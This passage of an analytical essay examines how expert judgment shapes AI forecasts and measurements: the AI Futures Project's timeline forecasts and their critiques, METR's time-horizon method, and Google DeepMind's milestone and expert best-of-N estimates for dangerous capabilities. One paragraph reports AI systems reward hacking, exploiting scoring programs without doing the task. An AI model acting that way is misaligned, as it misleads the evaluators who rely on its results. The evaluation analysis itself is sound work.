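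The appendix records some of the guesses in enough detail for an outsider to check them. For the feedback gap, Lifland estimated that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would add 1 to 18 months. He put this at only 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by "2 to 10". He assumed earlier progress would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, so he multiplied again by 10% to 50%. He gave the calculation to OpenAI's o3-mini and kept the resulting range of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

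His simulation treats such ranges as 80% intervals of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve whose median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. If the three ranges are independent, the numbers as written give a median of about 4 months and a range of 0.7 to 27, which doesn't match what he published. But 5% of the way implies multiplying by 20, not 10, and using 20 gives a median of 6 and a range of 0.8 to 45, exactly his figures. The "10" was evidently a slip in the text that didn't affect the forecast. Nobody could have found it or shown that it was harmless without the written steps. However, the steps don't show that 1 to 18 months was a sensible starting range.

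### What a critic found in the code

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique. One complaint was that the simulation drew most inputs at random from a range on every run but kept two fixed. It always started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart has clear error bars, and it always used 10% for the speed-up or slowdown of the doublings. The forecast gave no reason for choosing 10%.

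A Reddit user had already produced strange results from the simulation by replacing its 15-minute start with 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take another 13 years at a constant doubling time. On the faster curve, they raise Lifland's total only from 37 months to just under 45. The most likely arrival date in the altered simulation was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

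Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. He argued that the case for ever-faster doublings is stronger at long horizons than at short ones, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of that faster growth. This is reasonable, but the April code did not link the two inputs, so an outsider who varied only one got a result that Lifland would have rejected. The Vary check needs a record of such links as well as a list of inputs.

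titotal also found places where the code and the description did not match.

- The authors described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the fit gave a date in 2026 for reaching the level of the best humans. The code did not use the fit. Each forecaster had typed in a range by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first wrote that the authors had left these ranges out of their description, then found them in a table and apologized, but still thought that readers would assume the fit fed the simulation.
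- The authors had circulated a graph of a curve bending upward, with a caption about doublings getting 15% easier. The simulation used 10%, and it had not produced the curve at all. Lifland compared the graph with real runs and agreed that it did not represent them.
- What the authors called the exponential case was not exponential in practice, since the assumed help from AI sped it up as well.

titotal also objected to the shape of the forecast's curve. METR had only 11 data points, and two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them almost equally well. Extended to 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Changing the inputs in the published code cannot reveal this, because the shape of the curve is part of the program, so titotal had to write a different model to show it.

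titotal also ran the equation for AI's help with research backward in time. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

### The reply and the repairs

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to correct several points. They dropped an argument for the faster curve based on the delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that the delay was evidence against that curve. They also accepted that the RE-Bench stage might be unnecessary. They did not accept titotal's main conclusion, arguing that the model was still the least bad one available and that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even when no data exist. They defended adjusting a fitted curve by intuition. Lifland conceded that the number of hand-set inputs was a reason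 to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned some of them, without meaning to, toward what he already believed.

By then he had changed the model. In an update dated May 2025, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, he varied the 10% at random, made the faster curve more likely to start as horizons lengthen, and allowed for diminishing returns to research. He ran 5,000 simulations for each change and listed its effect separately. Allowing for diminishing returns moved the median of the time-horizon simulation 13 months later, and varying the 10% moved it by one month. In total, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon simulation and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation.

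In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. They also reported a bug in the equation that titotal had run backward. They had meant to grow only the part of the speed-up above 1, but the program grew the whole number. Halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the intended calculation gives 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1), or 1.87, while the program got 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months. The forecast had passed Rerun despite the bug, which was found because the equation was public and somebody could compare it with the intended calculation.

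### The last column

titotal did not discuss the all-things-considered forecasts, because the authors had published no further information about them. Lifland and Jurkovic had said only that these took the two simulations into account along with other influences, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Yet their headline chart assumed no major catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no serious supply disruption, so it is hard to see how much geopolitics was left to adjust for.

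Lifland's unexplained adjustment became a problem when the model changed. In April his preferred simulation gave December 2028 and his overall forecast was 2030. In May the simulation moved to March 2030. His overall forecast should then have moved to 2031 or later if he had been adding a year or so for things outside the model, but it could have stayed at 2030 if he had been allowing for flaws he had since repaired. The updated results table still showed only the April overall forecast, and readers had no way to work out the new one.

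In December 2025, eight months after making the adjustment, he wrote that his instinct had been to push the forecast later because of "unknown unknowns", and that 2030 now looked more right to him than the simulation's date. He and Jurkovic had published a different reason in April. He may well have had both reasons in mind then, but he recorded the "unknown unknowns" only after seeing which way the evidence had moved.

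### Writing the intuition down

On December 31, 2025, the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on a website where visitors can adjust the inputs and see how the dates change. It forecasts a slightly different milestone, the *automated coder*, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the old milestone, the new model gave December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs, while the old time-horizon simulation had given January 2027 on the faster curve. The group attributed about two years of the five-year difference to expecting less help from AI before the milestone, and about a year each to new input values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments use.

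This time Lifland and Kokotajlo also explained their personal adjustments. The model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, with a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because he thought the model probably had mistakes and limits he didn't know about, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways it left out. A supplement lists the other adjustments he considered. Kokotajlo moved his own dates a year later than the model's and widened the range in both directions. He also said that private information, which nobody else could examine, pulled him toward earlier dates.

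Against the four checks, the two versions compare as follows:

| Check | April 2025 simulations | April 2025 all-things-considered | December 2025 model | December 2025 adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes, as a simple shift in dates |
| Trace | Partly: reasons for most inputs, none for the 10% | Fails | Mostly passes | Partly: reasons given, some evidence private |
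| Vary | Passes for inputs, not for the shape of the curve | Fails | Passes for more of the structure | Partly: a reader can remove the shift |
| Repeat | Partly, by FutureSearch | Partly, by FutureSearch | No separate team | No separate team |

The unexplained forecasts partly passed only one check, Repeat, because FutureSearch also gave an overall date. Its median was three years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's. But nobody wrote down how they got from the simulations to the overall dates, so only the part of these differences that comes from the simulations can be explained.

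Lifland's December record is much better than a bare number because a reader who thinks that data will be plentiful knows which part of his reasoning to reject. But his reasons don't determine the length of the delay. A second forecaster could accept all of them, including "unknown model limitations", and choose 6 or 40 months instead of 18 without making a mistake. His announcement also gave one combined shift rather than a separate size for each reason, so a reader who rejects the point about data doesn't know how many months to subtract.

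### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project began to publish regular updates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), released in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Readers had trouble keeping the versions apart even before that. A dated list of the group's posts (AI Futures Project, 2026) includes one from January written only to correct misunderstandings about how the forecasts had changed.

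The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), stopped relying on time horizons alone, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite one would be enough. It added two other ways of setting the milestone, one based on company revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author then used their own judgment to weight the three methods.

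Their simplest uplift model, which can be worked by hand, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. In his notes, he treated 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and he also had a survey in which Anthropic's staff put the figure at 4 on average. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.04 gives 44 months and starting at 4 gives 13.

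The origin of the doubling time is even less certain. The staff surveys implied about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly deferring to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that uplift was growing more slowly. An outsider can trace the number no further than these two people's impressions.

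Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have favored values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

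The three forecasters then adjusted the model's output in different ways. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, because the world seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland again moved his later, for the same two reasons as in December. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. This was not a proper Repeat, because they had set their own inputs and talked to one another, but it shows that three people who know a model equally well can disagree even about the direction in which to correct it.

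Halstead handled one adjustment differently, in a way that is easier to reproduce. He thought the model allowed too many very slow transitions from the automated coder to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. He wrote a rule to correct this instead of moving the final date. For each simulated future, he drew a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and cut off anything longer. Another rule set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the runs. The numbers are still guesses, but anyone can apply the rules to next year's model, which they can't do with a shift that somebody judged by eye.

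In the August post, the forecasters also acknowledged that they had never settled whether they were predicting when the milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if only technology held them back. Some had assumed the first and some the second. They used the second from then on. Earlier differences between their overall forecasts are therefore hard to interpret, since part of the difference may have come from answering different questions.

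Three months later they changed their forecasts far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their biggest reason was a METR report from five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

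The forecasters updated the model by filtering. They kept its inputs, simulated many futures, and discarded those that did not match the estimated speed-up. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a clear procedure that others could repeat. But fewer than 4% of runs survived, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, so the result comes from the extreme edge of the forecasters' input ranges, where they had the least evidence. The forecasters investigated why the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

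Not all readers of the report changed their forecasts as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only then reacting to things they should have noticed months earlier.

Outsiders cannot settle this by examining the main input. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which is one way to get 1.7 from a doubling, AI's share ranges from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. Outsiders can put any of those values into the filter but cannot judge which is most likely, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

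Critics who want to test the forecast have to use other sources. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does there. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extensions of METR's trend. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company behind the new forecast, because it had not released comparable figures.

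## METR's time horizons: human time estimates inside an AI measurement

METR's trend, which these forecasts extend, also depends on expert judgment. Most people know it as a chart with a dot for each AI system and a line rising steeply through the dots. To place a dot, METR needs to know how long its test tasks take a skilled person. For most of its longest tasks, METR has no measured time and uses a researcher's estimate instead.

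### From tasks to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps.

1. Choose the tasks. The 2025 suite had 170. Of these, 66 take a person only seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take between one minute and 30 hours. The other 7 came from RE-Bench.
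2. Find out how long each task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours.
3. Run the AI system on every task several times (about eight in 2025) and mark each run as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises.
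5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's 50% time horizon.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon h and a slope β. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

Suppose a system has a horizon h of 60 minutes and a slope β of 1. On a four-hour task its odds of success are 60 to 240, or a 20% chance. On a 15-minute task the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is still 60 minutes but the 80% horizon drops to about 6. A program finds the h and β that best fit the recorded passes and fails. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

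### Choices that people made along the way

METR chose tasks that a program can score. This removes the grader's judgment, which can vary widely. When METR asked people to grade solutions to real problems in its own code, the scores of the code's maintainers correlated at 88% to 91%, but those of outside contractors at only 50% to 60%. Automatic scoring also leaves out work whose quality is a matter of opinion, and AI systems do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

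The choice of who counts as skilled matters even more. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they did not know the code they were working on. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on problems in METR's own code. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so a suite could include it as either a 5-minute or an 81-minute task. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted AI success better than the maintainers' did, so a two-hour horizon refers to two hours of work by a capable newcomer.

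Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Unusually fast people make every task look shorter, which lowers every horizon. If they are faster by the same factor at all task lengths, the horizons are too low but the doubling time doesn't change.

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its task times. Kwa and colleagues argued that many failures were uninformative about the task because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early. They acknowledged that excluding failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. When they applied their time horizon method to the contractors, the human time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people for up to eight hours on a task.

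Before testing an AI system, METR's staff choose the *scaffold*, the program that gives the system tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a separate set of practice tasks. This process, called elicitation, affects the result. In January 2026 METR reported that its estimates changed when it moved the 2025 tasks from its own testing platform to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this is chance, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, scored significantly higher on the old platform.

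Some systems also pass by *reward hacking*, exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff look for such runs manually and with keyword searches and language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. A pass in METR's data can therefore depend on reviewers' judgment as well as the program's output.

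### The long tasks that nobody timed

In the 2025 suite, 21 of 169 tasks had estimated times, about 12%. METR released a larger suite, version 1.1, in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of its tasks use an expert's value, because METR had no valid human times for them. The share is far higher among tasks of eight hours or more, for which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these counts:

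| | Version 1.0 (2025) | Version 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human times | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks with estimated times | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

METR doubled the number of long tasks without timing people on any more of them. Five long tasks have human times, and these are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since version 1.1 contains exactly five of those. For RE-Bench, METR gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best result they could, and set the pass mark at the average score. If the five are the RE-Bench tasks, METR did not measure a human time above eight hours for any task in the suite.

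A researcher estimates a task's length from evidence such as informal trial runs and the lengths of similar tasks, and may consult an expert. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares such estimates with human times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task rated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. Single human attempts were only slightly better, with 80% within a factor of 3. The advantage of timing people comes from averaging several attempts. By METR's noise figures, the mean of four successful attempts falls within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

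These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If a suite contains many tasks of around 10 hours and the estimates scatter widely, most of the tasks rated at 25 hours will have been overestimated. An AI system that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did, so METR suspects that its figures for the strongest systems are too high. Kwa and colleagues had worried about the opposite error for long tasks, because METR ignored failed human attempts. That concern applies to tasks that some people finished and others did not. It applies less to the 26 long tasks without human times, where the error comes from the researchers' estimates.

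### One system, seven answers

In March 2026 METR found that a penalty mistakenly left in its fitting program had made the curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The mistake led METR to publish an analysis of how much other choices matter. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest time horizon on the chart.

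| Change to METR's method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI system | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only the unpublished tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
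| Use only the unpublished tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, crediting a system with more passes shortens its horizon, which looks impossible. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed a few of them. To fit those failures, the program makes the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Few long tasks are hard enough to offset this. A few failures on trivial tasks had therefore added three hours to the published horizon.

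To correct for noise, METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The horizon was lower on unpublished tasks almost entirely because that set leaves out RE-Bench, whose tasks are public and on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the RE-Bench tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

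METR concluded that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside its published range and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". But every change in the table lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is at the high end of the defensible figures. The common slope, which gives about 8 hours 20 minutes (worked back from its noise-corrected figure), also predicted results on tasks that METR had held back from the fit better than any other method.

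### What an outsider can redo

METR publishes its analysis code and its data, which include the human time for each task and the result of each AI run. It keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train their systems on them. In version 1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%) are public.

The time horizons therefore pass Rerun, and they do well on Vary. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the chart from the public data using the common-slope method. They then dropped the assumption that a task gets steadily harder for AI as its human time grows. In the data, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Their curve predicted held-out results better than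 METR's did, and for some systems it gave horizons outside METR's 95% interval.

They also found that a system's repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result, so eight runs provide much less evidence than eight independent runs would. If runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all fails. The actual share is 83%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong in November, applies the same kind of reanalysis to the human times. METR's program treats each time as exact, but carrying the uncertainty in the times through to the final results widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, a change about as large as METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6 but in the opposite direction. The doubling time moved by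 less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These choices about the human times therefore matter less to a forecaster who uses only METR's doubling time than to one who also uses its latest horizon.

The one important exception is if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could change too. The published data don't show whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test it.

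Kwa and colleagues had already encountered an error of this type when they repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for which other people had estimated human completion times. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent systems on METR's own tasks. The estimators had rated the easiest tasks as shorter than METR's contractors found them, which lowered the horizons of weak systems more than those of strong ones and made progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues thought this might explain the shorter doubling time, although the tasks also differed.

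It is harder to trace an individual estimate back to the reasons for it. METR describes in general how its researchers make estimates, but an outsider who doubts a 20-hour estimate can't judge it without seeing the task, and 85% of the suite's tasks are private. Nobody outside METR can run a new AI system on the full suite either.

The nearest thing to Repeat is *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar measurement by someone else. It applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and also finds that a single curve fits the data well. But a language model estimated how long the tasks would take a median AI researcher working without AI help, while METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench. As with the two earthquake studies, nobody could say which of these differences would explain any gap between the results.

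### A new suite and a stretched scale

Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. METR's January table gives horizons under both versions for seven AI systems:

| AI system | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
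| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Estimated time horizons fell for the weakest systems and rose for the stronger ones. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although none of the systems had changed.

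*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 12, 2026. For the seven systems measured under both versions of METR's suite, it fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons. The line would have a slope of 1 if the new suite had raised or lowered every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a system with ten times another's horizon under version 1.0 has about sixteen times the other's horizon under version 1.1. This stretching of the horizons would by itself shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, close to what METR reported.

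The same calculation on the seven pairs in the table gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa used figures from after METR's March correction, which may explain the difference. The interval only just excludes 1, and leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Seven systems is a small sample, and Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. The evidence for some stretch is therefore moderate, and its size is uncertain. Anyone who joins version 1.0 and version 1.1 figures into one series should allow for a possible stretch.

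The audit also listed 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly benchmark results along with a few field experiments and other measurements. METR's version 1.1 accounted for 52 of them, or 73%. Costa chose the sample, so this is not METR's share of all AI testing. But someone who collects dozens of dated measurements of AI progress may have collected mostly one organization's work.

Those 52 results are not independent replications, because METR used the same tasks, human times, scoring process and type of curve for all of them. If a researcher rated a 5-hour task at 20 hours, the error affects the result for every system that attempted it, and testing another system doesn't reveal the mistake. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that errors in the horizons were highly correlated between systems. They were more confident in the trend than in any one horizon for that reason, since an error that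 multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time.

Costa calculated that 1.85 equally large sources would produce the same degree of concentration. He does not blame METR for this, and notes that METR's record of its own changes and limitations made the analysis possible. The field lacks a second long-running program to compare with METR's, one that tests many of the same systems with its own tasks and human times. Earthquake regulators had such a comparison in the 1980s.

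### At the top of the suite

A horizon estimate is most reliable when the system passes some tasks and fails others around the 50% point. Once the system passes nearly every task, many different curves fit the results almost equally well. Version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated" weeks after its release.

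In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end of the interval is about half of 16 hours, so "at least" does not mark a firm minimum. When METR added the result to its page in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

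Outsiders could not run that early, unreleased version. They could refit the curve, and Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data to compute a chart that ends with Claude Mythos. But outsiders had to accept the passes and fails as METR recorded them, including the reviewers' decisions about cheating. They couldn't try another scaffold or see whether the model would fail a long task on a second attempt. The result also depended on private tasks, and most of the human times for the longest tasks were estimates.

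Some analysts now leave such results out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's trend and drops every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, following METR's fitting rule. This keeps unreliable points out of the trend but also excludes the strongest systems.

METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026. It covers public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks. METR estimates that some would take humans far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. In one, AI systems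 designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Longer tasks extend the range of the measurement, but METR has rarely timed people doing them, so its estimates of how long they take will probably matter more. The open-ended tasks again require graders, which automatic scoring had made unnecessary. METR's staff are well qualified to judge whether a new test would be useful to them, though another group with different needs might disagree.

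Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that longer tasks might not follow the pattern of the existing ones. Human time could again fail to predict difficulty over some range of task lengths, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a tenfold rise in the horizon would then mean much less than it appears to. Their method can detect such a range, but only if METR publishes the run results and human times for the new tasks, as it did for the old ones.

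## Google DeepMind's tests in which an expert steps in to help the model

A 50% time horizon like METR's is not enough for safety testers, who also need to know about tasks that a system almost never completes. If a model can carry out a harmful task once in 1,000 tries, someone who tries several thousand times will probably succeed, but a tester who runs the task 100 times will most likely see only failures.

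In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate such rates. They first ran the whole task repeatedly and counted successes. If there were none, they split the task into *milestones* and measured each one separately. Where the model could not pass a milestone, they used *expert best-of-N*, in which a person chooses among several of the model's attempts at each step and the testers measure how much this helped. Both methods estimate the success rate for a task that nobody saw the model complete, and both depend on the testers' judgment.

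### Multiplying the milestones

To test a milestone, the testers start the model from a state in which all earlier milestones are complete, run it many times and record how often it passes. They then multiply the results:

P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two), and so on.

Suppose a task has three milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, so its true success rate is 1 in 1,000. In 100 runs of the whole task, testers would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any success. In 100 attempts at each milestone, they would see about ten successes per milestone. Their estimate of the overall success rate would then typically be off by about half the true rate, compared with three times the true rate for 100 full runs.

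The saving depends on the assumption that the model must pass these milestones in this order. The testers also choose how to divide the task into milestones, which matters most when the model fails at all of them. Phuong and colleagues handled that case by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand and updating on the results. Ten failures in ten runs give an average estimate of 1/12 for a milestone. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The average estimate for the whole task is then (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700. If they had split the same task into two longer milestones and again seen only failures, the average would have been 1 in 144.

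*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts someone could make before the failures no longer support 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is below 1%. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the limit is 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit is 10. The forty failures don't show which assumption is right. Both limits also assume that the model does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting states.

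These outsiders could rerun the arithmetic and vary the assumptions more than two years later only because the counts were published, not just the upper limit.

### Counting the expert's help in bits

In expert best-of-N, the expert has to predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed, rather than grade finished work.

Suppose a task has three steps, and at each one the expert picks one of the model's ten attempts. Picking one item out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, so three picks provide about 10 bits of help. The naive estimate of the model's chance of succeeding unaided is then 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, which is the chance of picking the same three attempts at random (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If the expert takes the first attempt at one step, that step involves no help, and the estimate rises to 1 in 100.

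Phuong and colleagues used a finer rule. Software sorts the attempts by the probability the model assigns them, and the expert takes the first one that looks likely to make progress. Choosing the attempt in position i counts as log₂(i(i+1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first attempt, 1/6 for the second and 1/30 for the fifth. Over an endless list these factors sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

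Here are four invented experts guiding the same model through the three steps:

| Expert | Positions chosen | Help, in bits | Estimated unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 5 | 10.1 | 1 in 1,080 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 6.2 | 1 in 72 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1 in 8 |
| D | 2, 4, 8 | 13.1 | 1 in 8,640 |

Experts A and B saw the same thirty attempts and disagreed only about whether the first attempt at the third step was worth pursuing, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 15. Expert C accepted the first attempt every time, and the resulting estimate would be the same whether the model was doing well or C was lenient.

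### Ten tasks with a known success rate

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the two methods on ten harmless programming, logic and math tasks whose true success rates could be measured. Each task had two to eight milestones. They gave most of the tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the easier ones to the older GPT-3.5. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they made three guided runs per task.

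They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. The milestone method did well on this test, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5% interval on only one task. Under the more realistic grading, only the final answer counted. The true rate was then higher than the milestone estimate on all ten tasks, and outside the interval on seven. Five of the tasks show the pattern:

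| Task | Full runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
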